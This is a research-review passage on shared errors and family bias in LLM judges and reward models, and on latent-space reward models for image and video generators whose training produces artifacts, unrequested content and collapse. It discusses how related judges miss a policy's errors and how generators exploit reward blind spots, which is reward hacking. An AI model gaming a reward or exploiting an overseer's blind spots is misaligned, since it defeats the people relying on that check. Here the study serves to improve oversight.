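Sharing a company or an architecture predicts more overlap in two models' errors, but neither factor accounts for most of the overlap. On Helm, high accuracy in both models adds about six times as much overlap as a shared company does. On HuggingFace, company and architecture together add more than accuracy does. In all three datasets, the baseline overlap is much larger than the increase from any of these factors.

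This agreement may come from the test rather than the models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and any competent model might choose them. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the overlap among accurate models, because those models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Shared errors distort grading when one model judges another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, that model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

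### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If the models actually agree 64% of the time, κ is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1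 − 0.52) = 0.25. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, again without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation averaged 0.84, but part of it reflects real quality, since the judges were fairly capable and the models that resembled them tended to be capable too. With the judged model's accuracy held fixed, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges but remained significant for all nine.

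In one example, a judge model rated a related model above a more accurate one. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. But when Qwen2.5-72B judged their written answers, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. The models date from 2024 and earlier. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's much stronger models may be even more similar.

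These results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the favoritism, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that yet.

### Judges that prefer their own family's writing

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a judge that ranks its own family highly might be biased or might be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish bias from accurate judgment. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge scored its own text. Each comparison divided one point between the two answers.

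All four judges favored their own model families, scoring their families' answers between 0.034 and 0.084 higher than the other three judges did. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 on average, while the other judges gave them 0.421, a bias of 0.076. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would miss this bias, because the Yi judge gave other families' answers 0.501. The same comparison would put the Qwen judge's bias at 0.160 instead of 0.076, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers.

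The researchers collected human verdicts on a sample of the comparisons to check whether the judges were detecting real differences in quality. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the family effect. The check is rough, because the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

Familiarity statistically accounts for much of the effect. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text a probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' text. When the researchers added this predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They do not interpret the 61% as a causal share, since something else could make text from the judge's own family both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

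Other studies find that favoritism varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Older Claude models barely favored even their own text, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower than its quality deserved. A model shares all its weights with itself, so shared weights alone aren't enough to produce favoritism.

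In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes the judges' rankings of their own answers, so it mixes self-preference with family preference. The rubric does not seem to be the cause, because seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers without a rubric. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by targeting two suspected causes, response style and post-training data.

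### Reward models and their base models

*RewardBench 2* (2025) looked for the same bias in reward models, rather than in language models that grade in words. It compared how reward models with different base models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked text from their own base model's family slightly higher than the other reward models did. Because every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain this.

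This study also separated the effect of the base model from that of the preference data. Reward models favored Tulu's text more when their preference data included Tulu's answers. But among reward models trained on the same data, those built on a given base model still tended to favor that model's text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the base model affects the values reflected in a reward model's scores. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27 positive prompts of this kind, those built on Llama ranked words about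 individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever.

The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and persisted. A reward model can therefore inherit a leaning that did not come from its preference data. However, this difference in preferences does not show that either model has a blind spot.

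Preference data can also override the base model's biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often a model prefers one prefix to another when the response stays the same. The base models had different preferences before reward training and similar ones afterwards. Whether a bias survives may depend on how directly the preference data relate to it.

### Rewards for a particular model's style

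Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how likely each answer was under each of ten language models, adjusting for length. From each model's value they subtracted the median for the other nine, so a high result means the answer is unusually likely under that model compared with the others. They correlated these results with the scores from five reward models.

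The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much stronger. The table shows four of the ten styles.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama-3.1-8B style | Qwen3-8B style | Qwen3-0.6B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
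| Skywork, built on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

All five reward models had their strongest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, which is not the base of any of them. The two larger Skywork models have nearly the same correlations, though they share only a training pipeline and not a base model. The one built on Qwen3-8B favors that model's style no more than the one built on Llama does. This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that reward models pick up styles from widely used preference data, and it gives little support to the idea that they inherit a preference for their own base model's style.

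Some of the correlation may also reflect a legitimate preference for better answers. Subtracting the median adjusts for text that is likely under every model, but if good answers are more likely under Qwen2.5-7B than under the other models, a perfect reward model would show the same correlation.

### Shared weights or shared training data

These studies rule out some simple explanations for the overlap between related models. Some effect of family or similarity remained after Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, Awuni and colleagues for predictability, and *RewardBench 2* and Christian and colleagues for preference data. But models in a family usually share pretraining data as well as weights or design, and none of these adjustments separates the effect of shared pretraining data from that of shared weights or design.

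The closest evidence is a small comparison by Goel and colleagues, which suggests that common training data can make models err alike without common weights. The developer of the Falcon models released one version that is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and another based on Mamba, a design so different that the Mamba version probably did not inherit the transformer's weights. Before instruction training, the two Falcon models had a κ of 0.06. The Falcon transformer had a lower κ with transformers from Llama (0.04) and Mistral (0.02).

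After instruction training, the order reversed. The Falcon transformer reached 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, which are unrelated to it, but only 0.11 with the other Falcon model. These results cover only one family, and all the values are low, but they suggest that the data used late in training can matter more than whether models belong to the same family.

Researchers could test directly whether shared weights cause shared blind spots by pretraining two language models on the same data from different random starting weights, then building a reward model on each with the same preference pairs. Both reward models would score outputs from a policy descended from one of the language models. If the reward model that shares the policy's ancestor missed more of the policy's errors than the other did, shared weights would be the likely reason. If both missed the same errors, the likely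 reason would be the data or the task.

### What a separate judge can catch

Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much an unrelated judge helps. Suppose a judge accepts only answers it would have given itself, and would get half of the questions the policy fails wrong. With the HuggingFace figures, a judge with the same company and architecture as the policy would accept 27% of the policy's wrong answers. An unrelated judge would accept 20%, and a judge whose errors were random would accept 6%, so choosing an unrelated judge closes about a third of the gap between a related judge and one with random errors. With the Helm figures, which cover only whether the models share a company, the share of wrong answers accepted would fall from 31% to 30%.

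A separate judge probably helps, but it is far from an independent check, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead any model that learned from similar text. Model metamers, by contrast, are artificial images and sounds found by searching for the peculiarities of one network, so unrelated networks mostly fail to recognize them.

Fein and colleagues found other failures shared by reward models from different families. All five models they tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that admitted uncertainty. All five also endorsed a user's wrong suggestion on questions they could otherwise judge correctly, at rates from 24% to 63%. Combining two of these models would leave such errors largely uncorrected.

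The benefit of verification also depends on the type of task. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. On questions of factual recall, checking takes the same knowledge as answering, so a judge that lacks the fact is little help, whichever model family it comes from.

A developer's name is also an unreliable guide to whether two models make errors independently. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A developer choosing a second judge would do better to measure how often each candidate accepts the policy's known errors, and to add human review or, where one exists, a program that checks answers.

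## Image generators trained against judges in their own latent space

The comparisons of language models used fixed answers, so they could not show what happens when a policy trains on a related judge's scores. Researchers have tested this on image generators, using judges that score latent codes without decoding them. The generators developed flaws, but the best-documented ones were features the judge could detect and scored wrongly. In the best-controlled experiment, a loss computed on latent codes produced visible artifacts, and changing the loss largely removed them while the codes stayed the same.

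### Turning a generator into a judge

An image generator learns by removing noise from the codes of real pictures. To do this well, its backbone has to work out what a picture contains. A judge reuses that ability in four steps:

1. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a code z. When the judge scores the policy, it skips this step because the policy already produces codes.
2. The judge mixes the code with random noise ε. In DiNa-LRM, the result is (1 − t)·z + t·ε, where the noise level t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise).
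3. The backbone processes the noisy code together with the prompt and the noise level.
4. A reward head reads the backbone's internal features and turns them into a score.

DiNa-LRM adds noise to a finished picture before scoring it because its backbone learned from noisy codes and works best on them. Liu and colleagues trained one version only on codes without noise, and it agreed with people on 64.9% of comparisons. A version trained at all noise levels, with the same formula for turning scores into probabilities, reached 70.7%.

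The main designs differ in how much of the generator they freeze. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* freezes only the autoencoder and retrains the backbone. Liu and colleagues use LoRA, which freezes the backbone's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, freeze the whole generator and add 32 trainable "registers", extra tokens that collect information from the generator's layers without affecting what the generator computes.

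| Judge | Built on | Frozen | Trained | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL | Autoencoder | Image backbone, text encoder, projection layers | People |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Autoencoder, original backbone weights | LoRA matrices, reward head | People |
| Latent Reward Registers | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium or FLUX.1-dev | Autoencoder, entire generator | Registers, one projection, readout, reward heads | Two judges that work on pixels |

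All three judges stay fixed while the policy trains. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes another such judge, which also scores the policy's codes directly when it shares the policy's latent space.

The reward heads differ too. LRM averages the backbone's features over all positions in the image and compares the result with a representation of the prompt, so a flaw in one small corner has little effect on the average. DiNa-LRM's head can give extra weight to individual positions.

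DiNa-LRM also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with one that allows for the noise. If the preferred picture leads by Δ points, the predicted probability that people prefer it is

Φ( Δ / √( 2(2t² + 0.01) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of half a point gives a probability above 99.9% at t = 0, but 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Noise hides fine detail first, so a choice that people made because of fine detail becomes hard to predict from a noisy code. The formula keeps the judge from becoming too confident in such cases. It improved average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%.

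### What preference tests leave out

Combining features from three noise levels raises DiNa-LRM's average accuracy to 72.5%, closer to the 74.8% of HPSv3, a judge that works on pixels. The remaining gap is small, but the tests may measure little of the fine detail in images.

Liu and colleagues repeated their recipe on other generators. The judge averaged 71.6% when built on SDXL, whose autoencoder garbles much more small text than that of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 69.9% when built on FLUX.1-dev, whose autoencoder preserves the most. The judge working from much coarser codes did no worse on these comparisons, although the backbones also differ, so this isn't a clean test of compression. Replacing DiNa-LRM's head with a plain average over positions lowered its score by only half a point, which also suggests that small local details seldom decide which picture people prefer.

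The random noise also limits how small a flaw the judge can detect. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each, with fresh noise each time. At t = 0.4, an average of only 2.3% of the repeats disagreed with the majority verdict for their pair. The preferred picture led by 0.93 points on average, while the noise typically moved a single picture's score by about 0.15. A flaw that lowers the score by a few hundredths of a point would be too small to detect in any one score, although training can average over many.

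The choice of training data can change what a judge responds to even when its encoder stays the same. In LRM's training data, the pictures people preferred often scored lower than the rejected ones on automatic measures of beauty or fit to the prompt. Versions of LRM were trained with different filters that dropped such pairs. With the strictest filter, the judge's score gaps had a correlation of 0.49 with gaps in beauty and 0.10 with gaps in fit to the prompt, as measured by CLIP. With the loosest, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45. The generators trained against these judges shifted in the same directions.

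The final filter kept 168,539 of 511,840 pairs and may have added a blind spot of its own. When people preferred a picture for a detail that CLIP misses, the filter kept the pair only if the picture also scored well on the automatic measures.

### A short run and a long run

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against DiNa-LRM in two ways. The short run used ReFL. In this method, the generator carries out most of its 40 denoising steps and then predicts the finished code, and the judge's gradient is used to adjust the generator's weights to raise the judge's score. The run took 150 training steps of 256 images each, or 38,400 images in total.

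The researchers used PickScore, which judges decoded images, as a held-out score. The proxy score and PickScore rose together. Both also rose when the researchers used the same latent-space judge to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger generator with a compatible latent space. Scoring in latent space halved peak memory and cut the arithmetic needed to compute the reward by 71.1% compared with HPSv3.

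The long run used Flow-GRPO-Fast, a reinforcement learning method that needs only scores, not gradients. At each training step, the generator produced 18 images for each of 32 prompts, or roughly 450,000 images by step 780.

Liu and colleagues report that in longer training PickScore stops rising or even falls, while the proxy score levels off or fluctuates. Penalties for moving away from the starting generator delayed this. At step 780 of the long run, the generator sometimes added people the prompt had not mentioned, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt did not ask for a photograph.

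The rise in both scores over 150 steps therefore offers little reassurance about longer training. Su and colleagues saw video quality collapse during training against a fixed latent judge, so the problem is not specific to this generator.

### Unrequested people and anime

Liu and colleagues give these two flaws as examples right after warning about pixel-level artifacts, but neither example supports the warning. A latent code preserves both flaws, because a person in a landscape is a large object and a change from photograph to anime alters the whole picture.

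Liu and colleagues observed that the judge gave higher scores to pictures containing people, which rewarded the generator for adding them. This is a biased preference rather than a blind spot, because the judge clearly responded to people.

The preference data are a likely source of this bias. If people in the training comparisons tended to choose portraits and polished illustrations, the judge could have learned to reward such images even when the prompt did not call for them. Liu and colleagues also found that DiNa-LRM tends to favor an attractive picture that departs slightly from the prompt over a plainer one that follows it exactly. They suspect that most judges built on vision models share this preference.

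A simple test would be to add a person to pictures that have none and compare the judge's scores before and after. If the score rises when the prompt asks for an empty landscape, the judge needs more training comparisons in which the picture with the unrequested person loses. Moving the judge to pixel space would not help by itself, because the person is equally visible in both spaces, and a pixel judge trained on the same comparisons could learn the same bias.

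### What PickScore can detect

A held-out score can reveal damage only if the damage affects the score. PickScore, which served as a held-out score, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices, and Liu and colleagues note that the quality of CLIP's representation limits judges built on it. Across the four preference collections, PickScore agreed with people 69.5% of the time, slightly less often than the judge it was used to check.

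PickScore also tracks a picture's fit to its prompt much more closely than its beauty. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* compared the score gaps that several judges assign to pairs of pictures. PickScore's gaps had a correlation of 0.49 with those from CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt, but only 0.07 with those from an automatic measure of beauty. An unrequested person makes a picture fit its prompt less well, so it might lower the picture's PickScore. A drift towards anime might change the score much less when the prompt leaves the style open.

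Fine artifacts are even harder to detect because CLIP models usually shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels on each side before processing it. This could largely erase a faint grid in a picture 1,024 pixels wide. The short run therefore provides good evidence that the pictures still fitted their prompts and had general appeal, but almost no evidence about fine texture, the subject of the warning.

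In a more direct check of LRM, five people compared generators trained against it with ones trained by two other methods, one of which uses a judge that works on pixels. On 200 prompts, the generators trained against LRM won on overall preference, visual appeal and fit to the prompt. Any damage to fine texture was evidently too small to outweigh the gains, at least after this fairly brief training.

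### The steps that make fine texture

Generators determine a picture's layout and style in the early denoising steps, when noise is high, and its fine texture in the last ones. If a judge's scores carry little useful information about texture, training on them in the last steps should help less.

The experiments on LRM fit this prediction. Its developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on chosen parts of the denoising process, where the noise level runs from about 950 at the start to 0 at the end. Training only between 950 and 750 gave most of the benefit. PickScore rose from 20.56 to 21.54, compared with 21.69 with training on every step. Training only between 200 and 0 left the generator slightly worse than before on all six measures reported. PickScore fell to 20.46, and GenEval fell from 42.6 to 40.1.

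Lost information is only one possible reason. Pictures that branch from the same nearly finished code differ very little, so few pairs had a score gap large enough for training, and some of those gaps may have been due to chance. The measures are also poor tests of texture. LRM's developers report that full training produced pictures with richer detail than training only at high noise, so the last steps did add some detail.

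Feng and colleagues similarly apply no correction from their own judge when the noise level is 0.2 or below, because corrections there bring little benefit and can distort fine details. Two latent judges with different designs thus gave poor guidance at the stage that produces fine texture. Testing pixel judges on the same nearly finished pictures would show whether they do better.

This also exposes a gap in the tests of DiNa-LRM, because neither run combined long training with direct pressure on fine texture. The long run used Flow-GRPO-Fast, which optimizes only the first three denoising steps, so it mainly trained the stage that sets layout and style. Changes to the shared weights can still affect later steps, but the flaws Liu and colleagues found were, unsurprisingly, in content and style. ReFL trains the last quarter of the process, where texture forms, but that run lasted only 150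 steps.

### Image quality under Latent Reward Registers

Feng and colleagues provide some evidence on decoded image quality. Their judge learns to reproduce the rankings of HPSv3 and ImageReward, two judges that work on pixels. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes latent judges trained in a similar way to predict the pixel-based scores HPSv2 and PickScore. These latent judges converged within 2,000 to 3,000 iterations.

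A latent judge trained like this cannot learn to detect flaws that don't affect its teachers' rankings. The registers' rankings correlated with their teachers' at 0.76 to 0.83, and the correlation was about the same at noise levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A code that is four-fifths noise retains little fine texture, so the teachers' rankings must depend mostly on coarser features.

Feng and colleagues first compute the next denoising step that the frozen original generator would take. They add a correction in the direction that raises the judge's score, sized at a fixed fraction of that step, and train the policy to match the result. The targets therefore stay close to the original generator's behavior.

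The table compares this with two methods that use HPSv3 to judge decoded pictures. ReFL uses HPSv3's gradient, while Flow-GRPO uses only its scores. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA estimate the quality of a decoded picture without a reference, and neither was used in training. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Training | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
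|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| ReFL, pixel judge | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
| Flow-GRPO, pixel judge | 10.26 | 74.3 | 0.692 | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| Registers, latent judge | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |

The latent judge produced the highest HPSv3 scores. The quality measures mostly held steady or improved, though CLIP-IQA fell slightly on FLUX.1-dev. The large losses in quality occurred with a pixel judge and ReFL. The same pixel judge did little or no harm with Flow-GRPO, so the training method seems to matter more here than whether the judge works on latents or pixels.

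These results are evidence against the idea that training on a latent judge generally ruins image quality. They don't show whether latent judges are safer than pixel judges, because training with the latent judge used a method that limits each correction and skips the last steps. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA are also learned measures and may miss faint artifacts.

### A perceptual loss computed on codes

*Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) provides the cleanest comparison, though on a related problem. Kang, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator to produce in one step the picture that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces in 50 steps from the same starting noise, penalizing the difference between the two pictures. They varied how this loss was computed but kept the generator and the task the same.

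The standard loss for this purpose is LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. It runs both pictures through an image classifier and compares the classifier's internal features, weighted to match human judgments of similarity. LPIPS works on pixels, so Kang and colleagues built LatentLPIPS, which works on latent codes. They trained a classifier on Stable Diffusion's codes for ImageNet photographs, then fitted the weights to the same kind of human judgments.

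Switching from pixels to codes lost little by the usual tests. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.3%, so compression had removed or obscured some information. But LatentLPIPS matched human judgments of similarity as well as LPIPS did. On artificial distortions, LatentLPIPS scored 74.3 and LPIPS scored 73.4. Both scored 63.2 on the output of real image-processing programs.

LatentLPIPS failed as a training loss because the one-step generator produced wavy, patchy artifacts. Kang and colleagues then made one change and called the new version E-LatentLPIPS. Before each comparison, they applied the same random transformation to both codes, such as a flip, rotation, shift, rescaling or blanked-out patch.

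The table gives each generator's FID, the counterpart of rFID for newly generated pictures. Lower is better.

| Loss | Computed on | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Codes | 110.55 |
| LatentLPIPS | Codes | 67.17 |
| E-LatentLPIPS | Codes | 22.95 |
| LPIPS | Pixels | 25.94 |

A measure can therefore match people's judgments on fixed pictures and still be a poor guide for training. DiNa-LRM's 71.5% also comes from fixed pictures, so it doesn't establish that the model is a good guide for training.

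FID does not measure blind spots, because a loss can detect every difference between two codes and still weight those differences badly. Squared error is zero only when two codes are identical, so it has no invariances, yet it gave the worst FID. Training on it tends to produce blurry pictures.

### Why random transformations helped

The codes must have contained the information needed to detect the artifacts, since a code determines everything in its decoded picture. The repair, E-LatentLPIPS, uses the same codes and the same classifier weights, which suggests that the classifier could also respond to the artifacts. The random flips and shifts add no information about a picture and only change how the code lines up with the classifier.

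Suppose a network reads only the first, third and fifth numbers in a row of six. It can't distinguish 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 from 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If both rows shift by one place, the ones move to positions the network reads, and it can tell the rows apart. A loss averaged over random shifts therefore has a blind spot only where the network misses the difference under every shift.

Real networks rarely skip positions entirely, but they often cover them unevenly. *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss* (2024) reports grid-like patterns in pictures from a generator trained to match features of a frozen network, and traces them to layers that read 3 × 3 patches spaced two positions apart. With that spacing, some positions fall in four patches, some in two and some in only one, so the training signal varies in a regular grid.

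Kang and colleagues give a different explanation for their own artifacts. They suggest that LatentLPIPS has a poor loss landscape, meaning that following its gradient does not reliably lead to a good picture. They tested this on a single picture by starting from a random code and adjusting it to minimize the distance to the picture's code. The result never matched under LatentLPIPS, and the loss stayed high, but the match was nearly perfect when they added enough kinds of random transformation.

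The LatentLPIPS loss was high, so it reflected the remaining mismatch, but its gradient did not lead to a fix. If the loss had been insensitive to that mismatch, it would have fallen close to zero while the picture still looked wrong. This supports the explanation of Kang and colleagues, although they also write that the latent loss has more "blind spots" than the pixel version. A loss can have both blind spots and gradients that fail to correct the errors it detects.

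Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) introduced the idea of random transformations in *E-LPIPS*. They found serious blind spots in the ordinary pixel version of LPIPS by pulling one picture towards a completely different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The altered picture could end up about 16 times as far from the original as the noisy copy in raw pixel distance. Adding random transformations, along with some changes to the network, cut this to 3 times. Agreement with people barely changed, at 69.2% compared with 68.7%.

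Kettunen and colleagues also measured how unevenly LPIPS and a simplified E-LPIPS respond to tiny changes in different directions. In LPIPS, the most sensitive direction affected the distance about 112 million times as strongly as the least sensitive one. In the simplified E-LPIPS, the ratio was about 26,000. LPIPS works on pixels, so latent compression cannot cause its insensitivity.

Kang and colleagues did not report a pixel loss with random transformations, so E-LatentLPIPS's lead over LPIPS does not show that codes are better than pixels. Their loss also differs from a reward model because it has a target picture, and the generator can do no better than match it. With a reward model there is no such target, so a generator may keep finding stranger pictures that score higher.

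A judge can rank finished pictures well and still have gradients that lead to artifacts, which is a problem for methods that follow those gradients, such as ReFL. Developers could try randomly shifting or flipping the latent codes before scoring them, but they would need to exclude changes that make the picture contradict the prompt, such as a flip when the prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate.

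### Adding a check in pixel space

Liu and colleagues did not test the pixel-space check that they propose. One way to write the combined reward is

R(z) = r(z) − λ · p(D(z))

where r is the latent judge, D is the decoder, p measures artifacts in the decoded picture and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This would help most with flaws that arise in decoding, or that the latent judge has never learned to penalize. It would do nothing about unrequested people unless p also measured fit to the prompt.

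The penalty would reduce the savings. In Kang and colleagues' setup, the loss took 117 milliseconds and 15 GB of extra memory per training step with LPIPS, compared with 12 milliseconds and 0.6 GB with E-LatentLPIPS. Adding a pixel loss at every tenth step would roughly double the average time spent on the loss, from 12 to 24 milliseconds. Peak memory would be as high as if the pixel loss were used at every step. Decoding a few images only to monitor them would need less memory, because no gradient has to pass back through the decoder.

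A compromise that needs less compute might be to compare features inside the decoder. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) trains a generator with a loss that compares features from several depths of the autoencoder's decoder, so the loss reflects what the decoder does with a latent code. The method compares each result with a real picture, which preference training does not have. A developer could perhaps compare it instead with the picture the starting generator makes from the same prompt and noise, but this would also penalize changes that people would welcome.

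Any such penalty becomes a new target for optimization. The attack by Kettunen and colleagues shows that a measure computed on pixels can have large blind spots, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training with a wide range of rewards that score finished pictures produces artifacts.

Another option is to train on several rewards at once. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generators trained on a single checkable goal often simplify or drop the background, which the goal does not cover. Its multi-reward method uses one shared latent backbone and a small head to predict each reward. Each head can use only the information in the backbone's features, but the rewards themselves can come from separate judges that examine the finished image.

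## Video generators trained against judges on the same backbone

DiNa-LRM and similar image judges start as copies of a generator and stay fixed while the generator trains. Video researchers have attached reward heads to layers that are still changing as the generator trains. In one setup, the videos collapsed within 100 training updates. The shared layers still reflected the change, but the reward head scored the changed videos highly, which suggests that the collapse happened mainly because the judge was scoring videos unlike any in its training data.

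### The case for sharing

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, give three reasons to build a video judge from a video generator. The generator can already process noisy codes at every stage of denoising. It processes whole clips, so the judge doesn't need to sample frames. They also argue that it is sensitive to the artifacts that generators produce.

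The claim about artifacts is the opposite of the worry about inherited blind spots. To test it, the researchers had annotators rate generated clips of people for implausible motion and deformed bodies, and kept only the roughly 24,000 clips that were clearly good on both counts or clearly bad on both. They trained a small network, or probe, on the frozen features of Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters and 40 blocks of layers. The probe classified 78.8% of test clips correctly, whichever block from 8 to 40 it read. VideoAlign, a judge built on a vision-language model, did equally well with its cutoff chosen to suit the test clips.

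The paper doesn't give the share of good clips in the test set, so it is hard to tell how far the probe's 78.8% accuracy is above guessing. Another judge, VideoPhy, reached 77.0% with its best cutoff. Since a cutoff can also put every clip in the same class, the larger class can make up at most 77% of the test set. If its share is close to that, the probe barely beat giving every clip the same label.

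Fine-tuning the generator's blocks along with the probe raised accuracy to 85.5% at the best noise level. The final judge, which uses the first eight blocks and learns which positions in the video to weight most, averaged 84.2% across noise levels. The generator's layers therefore hold useful information about deformed bodies and implausible motion, and fine-tuning makes that information easier to use. But these flaws are large, and the researchers did not test the judge on faint grids or lost texture.

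The judge did worse on videos from other generators. On clips from Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo, it was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a judge trained on those generators' clips. Mi and colleagues suggest that the judge had learned fine patterns peculiar to Wan2.1, which they call "fingerprints". But the gap between the two judges was 7 points on nearly clean videos, 16 points at medium noise and 6 points at the highest noise. Fine patterns are clearest in nearly clean videos, so if fingerprints were the whole explanation, the gap should have been widest there. They are at best part of it. Whatever the cause, the judge may also become less reliable as a generator trains, because training produces videos unlike those the judge learned from.

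### A supervised loss alongside the reward

The training method, PRFL, runs the generator from pure noise to a randomly chosen denoising stage, then adjusts its weights to raise the judge's score at that stage. The gradient passes through only the last denoising step. These updates alternate with supervised ones, in which the generator learns to remove noise from real videos, to keep its output close to real footage.

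The table gives results for the text-to-video version at the lower of two resolutions. VBench and VBench-2.0 are collections of automatic tests for generated video. The anatomy score is the percentage of frames without a detected deformity. The pixel judge, PickScore, scored only the first frame because scoring all 81 ran out of memory. PRFL scored the whole clip within 67 GB of memory.

| Training | Moving videos, own test | Moving videos, VBench | Anatomy, VBench-2.0 | Clips the latent judge passes, own test |
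|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 68.1% | 74.4 | 89% |
| Supervised loss only | 44% | 62.5% | 84.8 | 92% |
| Supervised loss and pixel judge | 38% | 62.5% | 84.9 | 92% |
| PRFL | 68% | 76.4% | 89.8 | 92% |

PRFL did best on motion and anatomy, but the supervised loss alone produced about two-thirds of the anatomy gain. The last column shows that the latent judge passed no more clips after PRFL than after supervised training alone. This suggests that PRFL optimized only weakly against the judge, though a pass-or-fail measure can miss smaller gains. The experiment is therefore a weak test of over-optimization. It also has no automatic measure of single-frame picture quality, where lost texture would be most likely to show.

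In a broader check, thirty participants made 2,250 comparisons of overall quality. They preferred PRFL to each of three other training methods, but the comparisons covered only 25 prompts.

Zhong, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Euphonium* that PRFL depends on real videos for its supervised loss. Mi and colleagues report how fast training runs without that loss, but not what the resulting videos look like.

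### Collapse under a fixed judge

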